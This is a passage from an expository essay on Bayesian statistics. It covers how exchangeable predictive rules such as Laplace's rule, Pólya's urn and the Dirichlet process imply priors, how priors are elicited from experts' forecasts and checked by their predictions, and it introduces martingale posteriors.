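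Few people would have an opinion on this comparison until asked. Bernardo and Smith motivate the symmetry by saying that the choice of coordinate system shouldn't affect a person's beliefs. This is convincing for the three components of a gas molecule's velocity, because the directions of the axes are arbitrary. It is much less convincing for three people's heights, because each axis represents one person's height and nobody has a reason to measure in a direction halfway between two people.

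In practice, the model usually comes before the judgement. Statisticians had used the normal distribution for well over a century before Smith published his condition. The judgement about light bulbs closely resembles a well-known property of the exponential distribution, that a bulb's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. Bernardo and Smith offer these symmetries only as judgements that someone might make. Predictive sufficiency is closer to ordinary practice, since people often keep a summary of the data and discard the rest. But a researcher who keeps only the mean and variance may well be doing so because she already has the normal model in mind.

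A condition derived from a model can still be a useful test of that model. If a researcher decides that the two records of ten heights are not equally probable, she learns that the normal model doesn't express her opinion, without having to think about μ or σ².

She might reply that the model is close enough. Dawid allows this for exchangeability, which he thinks people can often accept "at least to an acceptable approximation". For Smith's condition, the quality of the approximation depends on the forecast. With a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the normal model gives a probability of about one in 780 billion that a person is taller than 219 cm, yet several living people are. The model may work well for heights near the middle, but its forecasts of extremes come from the formula, not from anyone's judgements about tall people.

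More complicated models often have no such test. In regression, where the distribution of one quantity depends on the values of others, Poirier finds that the form of this dependence is chosen ad hoc in the usual derivations rather than obtained from a clear condition on observables. Poirier accepts that most researchers think in terms of likelihoods and priors, and is content for them to state a prior directly if their theory gives the parameter a meaning.

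## If predictions are specified directly, is there still a prior?

A forecaster might prefer to leave out a parameter that has no theoretical meaning and specify only a forecast for every possible sequence of past observations. If her forecasts treat an infinite sequence of observations as exchangeable, they imply exactly one prior, even if she never works it out.

### From forecasts to probabilities

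A predictive rule fixes the probability of every finite record by multiplication:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The rule can be as odd as she likes. Suppose she forecasts heads with probability 0.9 whenever the number of tosses so far is prime, and 0.2 otherwise. Two heads followed by a tail then have probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004, because the number of earlier tosses is first prime at the third toss. The probabilities of the eight possible records of three tosses still add up to 1, since her forecasts for heads and tails add up to 1 at every toss.

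Multiplication is enough for a fixed number of tosses, but for an endless sequence she also needs a theorem by the mathematician Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea. She can choose any distribution for the first observation and any distribution for the next one after each possible past, and the theorem guarantees that exactly one probability distribution for the whole infinite sequence agrees with all her choices. The theorem also requires the forecasts to depend on the past in a "measurable" way, a technical condition that excludes only pathological rules.

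Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning*, call this theorem the foundation of the predictive approach. One merit they see in the approach is that the forecaster can decide as she goes along. After ten results, she may choose any forecast for the eleventh. Coherence doesn't limit her choice. Even the prime-number rule is coherent, because all the betting prices it implies come from a single probability distribution.

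### When is a rule exchangeable?

The prime-number rule is not exchangeable, since it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.004 and tails, heads, heads a probability of 0.144. Fortini and colleagues proved that a rule is exchangeable exactly when it meets two conditions after every possible past:

- the forecast for the next observation doesn't depend on the order of the past observations;
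- the next two observations can trade places, so that "A, then B" has the same probability as "B, then A".

De Finetti had proved this for two outcomes in 1952.

Laplace's rule meets both conditions. After s heads in n tosses its forecast is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which depends on the number of heads but not on their order. For the next two tosses it gives

- heads then tails: (s + 1)/(n + 2) × (n − s + 1)/(n + 3);
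- tails then heads: (n − s + 1)/(n + 2) × (s + 1)/(n + 3).

The two products contain the same factors. After seven heads in ten tosses, both equal 8/39, or about 0.205.

The conditions are sufficient because swapping two neighbouring results doesn't change the probability of a record, and any reordering is a series of such swaps. If the fifth and sixth results in a long record are swapped, for example, the forecasts for the first four tosses stay the same. The trading-places condition preserves the probability of the swapped pair, and every later forecast stays the same because the order of past results doesn't matter.

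A rule can meet either condition without the other. *Theoretical Foundations of Predictive Bayes* (Fortini, 2025) gives an example in which the order of past observations doesn't affect the forecast. In one version, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each of the first two tosses and from then on uses the observed proportion of heads. After two tails, she considers heads impossible. The sequence tails, tails, heads therefore has probability 0, while tails, heads, tails has probability 1/8, so no prior on p leads to these forecasts.

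Fortini and colleagues also describe a rule under which swapping the next two results never changes their joint probability, but the order of past results affects the forecast. Suppose the first toss is equally likely to land heads or tails. If it lands heads, the forecast probability of heads on every later toss is 0.7, and if it lands tails, it is 0.3. Heads then tails has probability 0.15, as does tails then heads. But the forecast for the third toss is 0.7 after heads then tails and 0.3 after tails then heads.

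Exchangeability leaves a forecaster little freedom to choose her predictions as she goes along. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss and 0.7 after one head. Heads then tails has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so by exchangeability tails then heads must also have probability 0.18. Her forecast of heads after one tail therefore has to be 0.18/0.4 = 0.45. In the same way, her forecasts after unbroken runs of heads determine her forecasts after every other sequence of results.

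The conditions can also show that a familiar forecasting rule does not come from any prior. Many textbooks analyse counts such as daily accidents with a Poisson model and an "improper prior" for the mean θ, proportional to 1/√θ. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but it gives valid forecasts from the second day on. Fortini and colleagues asked which first-day forecast would fit these later forecasts. The trading-places condition requires the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, ... accidents to be in the proportions 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, .... These numbers add up to infinity, so no first-day forecast meets the condition. If the probabilities need only be finitely additive, as de Finetti held, the problem does have a solution.

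### The opinions in the coin rule

Pólya's urn gives a whole family of exchangeable rules for a coin. Let white stand for heads, and let the urn start with a white balls and b black ones. If each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, the forecast after s heads in n tosses is

(a + s)/(a + b + n).

The urn began as a model of contagion. Fortini and Petrone explain that in Bayesian statistics it describes how a person's information changes, not a physical process. The constants a and b therefore don't have to be whole numbers.

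To find the implied prior, work out the probability that the first k tosses all land heads:

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

This is the k-th moment of the *Beta distribution* with constants a and b, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Since the probabilities of such runs determine the mixing distribution, the prior must be this Beta distribution. When a = b = 1, the prior is uniform and the rule is Laplace's.

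| a and b | Forecast for the first toss | Forecast after 7 heads in 10 | Probability of 10 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.176 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0015 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.211 |

The ratio a/(a + b) is the forecaster's initial opinion, and the sum a + b measures how firmly she holds it. Someone who started with Laplace's rule and has seen 49 heads and 49 tails should set both a and b to 50. Someone who has seen no tosses still has to choose a and b, which amounts to choosing a Beta prior.

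### Three or more categories

The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson found a judgement that leads to a formula of this kind without assuming its form. He had invented exchangeability independently of de Finetti, calling it the "permutation postulate". In an article published posthumously in 1932, he added the postulate that the probability of the next observation falling in a category depends only on the number of observations in that category so far and the total number of observations. Johnson only sketched his proof, and Zabell (1984) completed it in *W.E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*.

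Suppose there are at least three categories, every finite record has a positive probability, and the observations are exchangeable but not independent. If nᵢ of the n observations so far have fallen in category i, Johnson's postulate then forces the forecast for that category to be

(nᵢ + kᵢ)/(n + K),

where each category has its own constant kᵢ and K is their sum. For an endless sequence the constants must be positive. The implied prior is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to several categories. Its density is proportional to the product of pᵢ raised to the power kᵢ − 1 over all the categories.

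Suppose the customers of a café order tea, coffee or juice, and a forecaster uses the constants 1, 2 and 1. Her initial forecasts are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Of the first ten customers, two order tea, three coffee and five juice, so her forecasts become 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14. If the eleventh customer orders juice, the forecasts become 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15. The probability of juice rises from about 0.43 to 0.47, and the other two fall.

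The café example also shows why the theorem needs a third category. Compare two records of ten orders with the same number of juices, where one has one more tea and one fewer coffee. The forecast for juice is the same in both, so the forecast for tea must rise by as much as the forecast for coffee falls. The rise depends only on the number of teas and the fall only on the number of coffees, and these numbers can vary separately because juice can make up the rest of the ten orders. The rise and fall can therefore always match only if each additional order of a drink changes its forecast by the same amount, which makes the forecast a linear function of the number of orders for that drink.

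If the café sells only tea and coffee, the number of coffees is the total minus the number of teas. Johnson's postulate then requires only that the forecast depend on the number of teas, which exchangeability already guarantees. Haldane's forecasts for a coin that may always land heads satisfy the postulate but don't lie on a straight line. With two categories, Zabell therefore has to assume directly that the forecasts lie on a straight line.

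For finite sequences, the constants can also be negative. Suppose a bag holds 20 sweets, five of them red, and someone eats each sweet after drawing it. After n draws, r of them red, the next sweet is red with probability (5 − r)/(20 − n). This is Johnson's formula with −5 as the constant for red and −20 as the sum of the constants.

From the 1940s on, Carnap unknowingly repeated much of this work. He was looking for a logic of inductive reasoning, and at first he set every constant to 1. Huttegger describes how Carnap later let the constants vary together and finally allowed each category its own. He would not have needed to make these changes if logic alone had determined the constants.

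Johnson's postulate is an opinion that a person may not share. A shop assistant who has sold many shoes in size 39 would probably think the next customer more likely to want size 40 than size 46. But under the postulate, the forecast for size 40 depends only on how many pairs of size 40 the shop has sold and on its total sales, so sales of size 39 are no more relevant than sales of size 46. Huttegger makes the same point with a wheel of fortune, where a result might make neighbouring results more probable. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that a mixture of several rules that satisfy the postulate can allow for this and remain exchangeable, though the mixture doesn't satisfy the postulate. Johnson didn't think his postulate applied everywhere.

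### Forecasts on a straight line

De Finetti distrusted priors that statisticians chose for mathematical convenience. Most of these are *conjugate* priors, which means that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. The Beta family is conjugate for coin tosses, since seeing s heads in n tosses turns a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a + s, b + n − s) posterior.

Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, pointed out that the usual definition of conjugacy hardly restricts the choice of prior. Multiplying every Beta density by the same positive, bounded function of p and rescaling gives another conjugate family. They found that if a forecast for a coin is a linear function of the number of heads, whatever the number of tosses, the prior must belong to the standard family, the Beta distributions.

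The phrase "whatever the number of tosses" matters because linear forecasts after one fixed number of tosses restrict only some of the prior's moments. For example, the prior split evenly between p = 0.211 and p = 0.789 gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule until three tosses have been observed.

For many models of continuous measurements, one observation is enough. Suppose the model is a bell curve with known variance and unknown mean. If the expected value of the second measurement is a linear function of the first, the prior for the mean must itself be a bell curve, unless the forecaster was already certain of the mean. After n measurements with average x̄, her expected value for the next one is then

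(n₀x₀ + nx̄)/(n₀ + n),

where x₀ is what she expected at the start and n₀ acts as an imaginary number of earlier measurements. The standard normal prior in the model with variance 1 corresponds to x₀ = 0 and n₀ = 1.

A similar result for Poisson counts was already familiar. Suppose someone expects two accidents a day and gives that opinion the weight of five days' data. After seeing 40 accidents in ten days, they will expect (10 + 40)/(5 + 10), or about 3.3, a day. In the Poisson model, this forecast corresponds to a gamma prior.

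Actuaries have used linear formulas to predict insurance claims since about 1920, a practice called credibility theory. Diaconis and Ylvisaker observe that in the models they treat, adopting such a formula with fixed constants is the same as adopting a specific prior. An actuary can therefore have a prior without writing one down. This holds only once the actuary has accepted a model for the data, because the formula determines the prior but not the model.

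In the bell-curve model, a straight-line forecast can predict a negative value for something that has to be positive. Fortini and colleagues study an alternative in which the expected next measurement is the mean of a bell curve cut off below zero. For one natural version of this forecast, they find that the prior for the unknown mean must be an exponential distribution.

### When new kinds keep turning up

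Johnson's formula needs a list of categories in advance. A biologist collecting beetles has no such list, because the next beetle may belong to a species that nobody has seen. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, dealt with this kind of case by allowing Pólya's urn a continuous range of colours. If n_B of the n observations so far lie in a set B, the probability that the next one does too is

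(αP₀(B) + n_B)/(α + n).

Here P₀ is the forecast for the first observation, and α is a positive constant. The forecaster reasons as if the next observation will copy a randomly chosen earlier one with probability n/(α + n), and otherwise be a new draw from P₀. If P₀ is continuous, a new draw never repeats an earlier value.

Blackwell and MacQueen proved that these forecasts converge, with probability one, to a random distribution that is always discrete, and that the observations are independent given that distribution. The implied prior is the *Dirichlet process*, which Thomas Ferguson introduced at about the same time by a more difficult route. If the possible outcomes are divided into finitely many groups, the groups' probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution, with constant αP₀(B) for each group B. The forecasting rule specifies in one line a prior over a huge space of distributions,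 which is very hard to do directly.

The biologist's choice of α expresses her opinion about variety. With α = 2, she expects about four species among the first ten beetles, and with α = 10, she expects about seven. Using the formula also commits her to an opinion she may not have noticed. With α = 2, the probability that the eleventh beetle belongs to a new species is 2/12, whether the first ten all belonged to one species or to ten different ones. Many people would think a new species more likely after seeing ten different ones.

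The probabilist Jim Pitman studied a more flexible rule, which gives a new species the probability (α + kθ)/(α + n), where k is the number of species found so far and θ is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, this probability is about 0.21 if the ten beetles all belong to one species and 0.58 if each belongs to a different species. The rule is still exchangeable, but it implies a different prior.

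Blackwell and MacQueen's rule gives absurd forecasts when applied to people's heights. With α = 2, after ten people of different heights, it gives a probability of 10/12 that the eleventh is exactly as tall as one of them. Observing a height of 171 cm also doesn't make other heights near 171 cm more probable. Fortini and Petrone therefore consider the rule suitable only for categories. These problems are obvious in the forecasts, but few people could have spotted them by inspecting a prior over distributions.

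### Why new exchangeable rules are hard to invent

An obvious repair is to spread out the weight of each observation, so that an observation of 171 cm adds a narrow bell curve centred there instead of adding weight only to 171 cm. The forecasts would be smooth and easy to compute, but they would not be exchangeable.

Fortini and Petrone report that exchangeability allows little smoothing in a rule of this form. To remove exact repeats, the forecaster essentially has to divide the range into fixed bins, as in a histogram, and spread each observation over its bin in proportion to P₀. With 5 cm bins starting at 170 cm, an observed height of 174.9 cm is evidence for a height of 170.1 cm but not for one of 175.1 cm. They call this "clearly limited for statistical applications".

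It is possible to invent new exchangeable rules. Berti and colleagues describe an urn whose colours fall into groups. After each draw, the urn gains balls of every colour in the drawn ball's group, in proportion to their original numbers. They prove that the draws are exchangeable, which to their knowledge nobody had noticed before. But they find the general conditions for exchangeability quite hard to check in real problems. In *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues give this difficulty as the main reason the direct approach had not developed further, and they turn to rules that are not exchangeable.

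### Has the prior gone?

Berti and colleagues write that a main advantage of the predictive approach is that "no prior probability is to be selected". Fortini, describing the same approach, says that "a prior distribution is still implicitly defined". Both are right, because a statistician can specify predictions without selecting a prior, even though the predictions imply one. Berti and colleagues say that, with exchangeable data, choosing a predictive rule uniquely determines the prior and may be as difficult as choosing the prior directly. Someone who objects to a uniform prior because it is arbitrary must also object to Laplace's rule, which implies that prior.

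The *Indian buffet process* provides an example of an implied prior. Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani devised it for things that can have any number of features. Each thing is a customer at a buffet, and each feature is a dish. The first customer takes a number of dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean θ. After n customers, the next one takes each dish already tried with probability m/(n + 1), where m is the number of people who have taken it. She then adds a number of new dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean θ/(n + 1). If θ is 3, the second customer takes each of the first customer's dishes with probability 1/2 and adds 1.5 new ones on average.

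The rule does not refer to unknown chances, and Griffiths and Ghahramani presented it without this prior. Fortini and Petrone recount that other researchers identified the prior only later, though it already existed because the choices are exchangeable. Under this prior, each dish has its own unknown chance that a customer will take it, and given these chances all the choices are independent. For θ = 3, about seven dishes on average have a chance above 1/10, and infinitely many have smaller chances. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) explores which simple judgements, similar to Johnson's, might characterise rules of this kind.

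De Finetti could accept an implied prior as a mathematical summary of a person's forecasts, as he accepted the hidden urn behind Pólya's scheme. The predictive approach meets his objection in this sense, but the forecaster's conclusions still depend on opinion just as much.

The approach does change which judgements she has to make. With a prior, she decides how probable it is that p lies between 0.6 and 0.7. With the coin rule, she decides how probable heads is on the first toss and how much a given run of results would change her probability of heads. These are opinions about tosses, so she can compare them with her other opinions about tosses.

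A formula also commits her to many forecasts that she never considered when she adopted it. Under Laplace's rule, for example, she is certain that any run of heads will eventually end, because the implied prior, like every Beta distribution, puts no probability on p = 1. Fortini and Petrone consider it important, in practice as well as in theory, to uncover the prior behind a rule. Here, doing so would alert her to an opinion that she may not hold, although she could also discover it by considering long runs of heads.

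## Can a prior be elicited by asking about observables?

A statistician can keep the parameter and its prior but ask an expert only about data the expert could see. The expert makes forecasts, and the statistician works backwards to a prior that would have produced them. *elicito* (2025), a paper on a software package for this job, calls the approach *predictive elicitation*. In *structural elicitation*, the expert instead answers questions about the parameters.

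Eliciting priors by asking about observables is an old idea. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, traces one branch of it to 1967, when Robert Winkler compared techniques for eliciting Beta priors. Winkler, Smiths and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, asked experts for predictive distributions because models and their parameters "are difficult to consider intuitively".

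### Working backwards from forecasts

Every prior makes predictions before any data arrive. If p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the distribution of the data for given parameters, the *prior predictive distribution* is

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Predictive elicitation uses this formula in reverse:

1. The statistician chooses a model and a family of candidate priors.
2. The expert forecasts some observable quantities, giving either probabilities or quantiles. (The 0.75 quantile, for example, is the value that she thinks the quantity has a 75% chance of falling below.)
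3. The statistician calculates what each candidate prior predicts for the same quantities.
4. The statistician picks the candidate whose predictions come closest to her answers.

Suppose an expert gives the first trial of a new process a 0.5 probability of success, and the second trial a 0.6 probability if the first succeeds. For a Beta(a, b) prior, this means that a/(a + b) = 0.5 and (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) = 0.6, so a = b = 2. The statistician therefore uses a Beta(2, 2) prior without asking the expert about the unknown chance p.

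Joseph Kadane and colleagues published an elicitation method for regression in 1980. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) describes and modifies it. A regression model might predict the yield of a chemical process from its temperature and pressure. The expert considers one setting of these conditions and gives her median forecast of the yield. She then splits the range above the median into two equally probable parts, and splits the upper part the same way twice more, which gives the 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 quantiles. Next she imagines that certain yields have been observed, and says how her median and upper quartile would change. From her answers at several settings, the statistician calculates a prior for the coefficients, which measure how much each condition affects the yield.

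Newer methods use a computer to find a prior that matches the expert's forecasts, so they also work when no simple formula connects the two. In *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020), the expert divides the possible outcomes into ranges and gives each range a probability. The method treats her answers as imprecise reports of what her prior predicts, and searches for the prior that makes those answers most probable. It also estimates a number, α, that is high when the chosen prior reproduces her answers well. When α is low, the model or the family of priors may not suit her opinion.

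Bockting, Radev and Bürkner replaced the calculation with simulation. The computer draws parameters from a candidate prior, simulates data from them and summarises the data in the same form as the expert's answers. It then adjusts the prior to bring the summaries closer to those answers, and repeats. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) extends this to priors of almost any shape, which a neural network builds by transforming a simple distribution. Pitcan observes that this line of work has no proofs about how accurate the resulting priors are.

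### Many priors fit the same answers

A prior with half its weight on p = 0.276 and half on p = 0.724 fits the expert's forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 as well as Beta(2, 2) does. The table shows what the two priors predict for the next trial after an unbroken run of successes.

| Successes so far | Beta(2, 2) | Half on 0.276, half on 0.724 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
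| 3 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.778 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.724 |

Asking for her forecast after two successes doesn't help, because both priors give 2/3. After three successes the forecasts differ by less than 0.015, and few people could state their opinion that precisely. But the choice of prior matters a great deal after ten successes, when someone who started from Beta(2, 2) is 77% sure that p is above 0.8 and someone who started from the other prior is certain that it isn't.

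Only a complete predictive rule would determine the prior. An expert answers only a few questions, and the statistician fills the gaps by choosing a family of distributions. The smooth shape of Beta(2, 2) therefore came from the statistician's choice rather than the expert's answers.

Even within the Beta family, some questions determine the prior much better than others. In 1983 Kathryn Chaloner and George Duncan proposed asking for the most likely number of successes in a set of trials, and how much more probable it is than the numbers on either side (Poirier gives the details). Suppose the expert thinks five successes in ten trials most likely. Five is about 1.03 times as probable as six under Beta(2, 2), 1.05 times under Beta(3, 3) and 1.12 times under Beta(10, 10), so a slight error in her answer can change the prior greatly. After ten successes in ten trials, the same priors give probabilities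 of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.67 for success on the next trial, which are much easier to tell apart. Consistent with this, the simulation in *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution for a Binomial Parameter* found Chaloner and Duncan's method more sensitive to errors in the answers than a method based on imaginary results.

With continuous measurements, a forecast of a single observation may not determine the prior. Suppose measurements vary around an unknown mean with variance σ², and the prior for that mean is normal, centred on 0, with variance τ². The first measurement then has variance σ² + τ². An expert whose forecast has variance 2 might have σ² = 1 and τ² = 1, or σ² = 0.5 and τ² = 1.5. To distinguish these cases, the statistician can ask the expert what she would expect the second measurement to be if the first were 2. The answer is 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the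 second.

The problem is worse in models with many parameters. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of the field, different priors can lead to similar predictions when a model's parameters are highly correlated. Hartmann and colleagues prove that their method finds the expert's prior as she divides the outcomes into ever finer ranges, but only if no two priors in the family lead to the same predictions.

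### Do people find these questions easier?

Hartmann and colleagues tried their method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. Each student gave probabilities for six ranges of height at each of four ages: birth, 2.5, 10 and 17.5 years. For comparison, the students also answered direct questions about the model's parameters. Some parameters, such as adult height, are easy to understand, while others control the growth curve in less obvious ways. All five students said they were more comfortable with the questions about heights and more confident in the resulting prior.

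The paper gives one student's priors alongside values that other researchers had estimated from real growth data. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Parameter | Estimate from data | Prior from forecasts | Prior from direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5 (0.9) | 176.2 (10.3) |
| Height near the growth spurt (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8 (2.0) | 129.1 (5.8) |
| Age near the growth spurt (years) | 14.6 | 13.4 (0.1) | 12.5 (0.8) |
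| A growth-rate constant | 1.2 | 3.3 (0.5) | 1.2 (1.1) |

The forecasts gave much better values for the heights than direct questions did. But they produced a prior tightly concentrated around the wrong age for the growth spurt, with a mean twelve standard deviations from the estimate based on data. Direct questions also did better for the growth-rate constant. Forecasts at four ages apparently left some features of the curve undetermined, and the fitting procedure gave those features priors that were too narrow.

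*PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, with 17 participants who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. Each used two tools, one for predicting exam scores from study hours and attendance, and the other for predicting gym members' weight from height and exercise. With the PriorWeaver tool, they built an imaginary dataset by adding people with plausible values. With the other tool, they spread probability over possible values of each coefficient. Both tools then showed them what their priors predicted.

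Fifteen of the 17 participants struggled to express what they knew about the coefficients. Ten resorted to trial and error, and the other seven reasoned about the observable variables first and translated the result into coefficients, in their heads or on paper. The participants were more confident with PriorWeaver (Z = −2.939, p < 0.01) and thought that its final priors matched their knowledge better (Z = −2.397, p < 0.05). Even with PriorWeaver, four found it hard to specify how the variables were related, and one explained that he had beliefs about only some of them.

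These results are mostly people's own opinions of the tools, and the tools differed in more than the kind of question. The way PriorWeaver sets the width of a prior is also a problem. It draws 100 samples of 50 rows from the imaginary dataset, fits the model to each sample, and uses the spread of the estimates as the prior. For an imaginary record with 60% heads, this procedure would give a prior for p centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, or about 0.035 if each sample had 200 rows. The software's designers chose the sample size of 50, so the width doesn't reflect how sure the person is of her expectations or how readily she would change her mind, and the imaginary dataset doesn't contain that information.

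The way someone asks about observables matters too. Goldstein and Rothschild's *Lay understanding of probability distributions* describes an experiment in which some people drew what a future sample would look like, and others answered direct questions about its median, extremes and quantiles. Pitcan reports that statistics calculated from the drawings were more accurate than the direct answers. In Pitcan's own method, experts give examples of a quantity and rate how plausible each one is. For the distributions studied, the ratings improve the estimate as long as their typical error is below roughly 60%.

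### When the answers don't fit together

Suppose the expert who said 0.5 and then 0.6 is also asked for her forecast after two successes, and says 0.8. No prior on p fits all three answers, because the first two require the third to lie between 0.6 and about 0.73. The lower limit comes from a prior with 5/6 of its weight on p = 0.6 and the rest on p = 0, and the upper limit from one with 5/6 on p = 0.4 and the rest on p = 1. Her three forecasts are coherent as betting prices, but they conflict with the judgement that an endless series of trials is exchangeable. A program that computes the closest fit will still return a prior, so she may never notice the conflict.

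People also have trouble saying how evidence would change their minds. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reviews experiments in which people gave too little weight to their initial information, to the new evidence, or to both. Underweighting the new evidence, called *conservatism*, makes an elicited prior look firmer than it should. If the expert's knowledge warrants a forecast of 0.6 after one success but she says 0.55, the fitted prior is Beta(4.5, 4.5) instead of Beta(2, 2). Her opinion then counts as much as nine earlier trials instead of four.

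Because people tend to revise their opinions too little when they see new data, a bias called conservatism, Garthwaite and Dickey asked for only one judgement based on imaginary data. Instead of asking for more, they told the expert that she would earn a reward for an accurate forecast and asked her to choose the experimental conditions for it. Her choice shows where she feels best informed. In Garthwaite and Dickey's experiments, people could do this task.

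They also avoided questions about rare outcomes. Kadane's method uses the expert's upper quantiles to estimate how much she knows about the size of random errors, measured in degrees of freedom. Suppose her median is 100 and her upper quartile is 110. In the distribution the method assumes, a 0.9375 quantile of 123.9 means ten degrees of freedom, while 122.7 means infinitely many, or complete certainty about the size of the errors. Few experts can place a quantile that precisely, and Kadane and colleagues found that such answers often led to extreme estimates.

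Experience with forecasting helps people judge how uncertain they are. When meteorologists gave ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the next day's highest or lowest temperature, about half of the ranges did. Most other people give ranges that are too narrow. But in an experiment with a single predictor, Garthwaite found that people's ranges were too wide, perhaps because they didn't realise how much a straight-line relationship had improved their forecasts. A statistician therefore can't correct for overconfidence by widening every range.

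One remedy is to show experts the conflicts and let them revise their judgements. *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* describes an early procedure in which people restated judgements that were inconsistent with their previous ones. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (2024) calls agreement between prior and posterior judgements the "litmus test" of an elicited prior. Its method is to ask experts what they would conclude from various hypothetical results of a clinical trial, and then find the prior that best explains their conclusions. In an application to a real trial, ten experts judged 16 hypothetical results, and their answers were much more coherent after two rounds with feedback. They may have thought harder about the trial, but they may also have learned to give answers that fit the formula.

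### Checking a prior by what it predicts

A statistician who already has a prior can test it by simulating data from it and judging whether the data look plausible. This is called a *prior predictive check*. Suppose adults' heights vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and the prior for the mean is normal, centred on 170 cm with a standard deviation of 50 cm. These assumptions give a probability of about 2% that the next adult is taller than 272 cm, the height of the tallest person on record. A statistician may accept the prior because its wide spread looks cautious, but can easily see that this forecast is implausible.

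A check can also separate priors that give the same predictions for short runs. Under Beta(2, 2), the probability of between 40 and 60 successes in 100 trials is about 30%. Under the prior split between 0.276 and 0.724, it is less than 1%, because the number of successes will most likely be near 28 or 72. An expert shown simulated records from both priors will probably recognise one as closer to her opinion, though she couldn't have distinguished the two from her forecasts after one or two successes.

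Checks matter most in models with many parameters, where individually harmless priors can jointly imply something absurd. *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) studies regressions in which each coefficient has a standard normal prior, so each added predictor widens the range of outcomes the model predicts. If the random errors have variance 1, the prior implies that five predictors explain roughly 83% of the variation in the outcome and that 30 explain about 97%. Hardly anyone asked directly about a real problem would give such high figures.

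One proposal is to use *predictively consistent priors*, under which the variance of the predicted part of the outcome stays bounded and stabilizes as the model grows. To get such a prior, one can start with the proportion of variation that all the predictors together explain and divide it among them. An expert can then judge one proportion instead of 30 separate coefficients.

In simulations with 100 observations and up to 30 correlated predictors, adding predictors eventually made forecasts of new data worse under the independent priors, but not under the predictively consistent one. The same happened when only 15 of 50 predictors mattered and the computer chose the order in which to add them. Statisticians often drop predictors to avoid this, and these results suggest that a better prior can make dropping them unnecessary. However, the two priors performed similarly in some cases with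 30 uncorrelated predictors, and none of the experiments had more predictors than observations.

A prior can meet this standard and still be badly wrong about the parameter that matters. In another experiment, Riha and colleagues simulated clinical trials with 150 participants, a treatment and 100 other predictors, and recorded how often a 90% interval contained the treatment's true effect. In the hardest case, the treatment accounted for a fifth of the variation the model could explain.

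| Prior | Intervals containing the true effect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only, no other predictors | 92% | 0.27 |
| Independent normal priors | 87% | 0.30 |
| One joint prior for treatment and predictors | 12% | 0.61 |
| Joint prior for predictors, separate prior for treatment | 90% | 0.27 |

The joint prior divided the explained variation among 101 coefficients, so the treatment's expected share was only about 1%, and its estimate was pulled most of the way to zero. Giving the treatment its own prior solved the problem. Both versions keep the overall variance bounded, so predictive consistency isn't enough to choose between them. A more specific forecast could be, such as the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients in a very large trial.

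## Can a posterior be built from predictions without exchangeability?

An exchangeable predictive rule implies a prior, but such rules are hard to invent, and many good forecasting methods aren't exchangeable. The representation theorem supplies no prior for these methods, so Bayes' theorem can't give a posterior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, use simulation to get a posterior from these methods.

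*Martingale posterior distributions* treats a parameter as uncertain only because observations are missing. Someone who had seen every toss of a coin would know the proportion of heads exactly. A computer therefore simulates the missing tosses from a person's own forecasts, calculates the parameter from the completed record, and repeats the process. The distribution of the calculated values is the *martingale posterior*. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions”*, say that the idea of defining a parameter by what the complete data would show goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1922.

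### Simulating the missing tosses

For seven heads in ten tosses and Laplace's rule, the procedure is:

1. Forecast the eleventh toss from the ten real ones. The probability of heads is 2/3.
2. Let the computer draw the eleventh toss with that probability.
3. Add the result to the record and update the forecast, to 9/13 after heads or 8/13 after tails.
4. Carry on until the record has, say, 1,000 tosses, and note the proportion of heads in it.
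5. Go back to the ten real tosses and repeat the whole run several thousand times.

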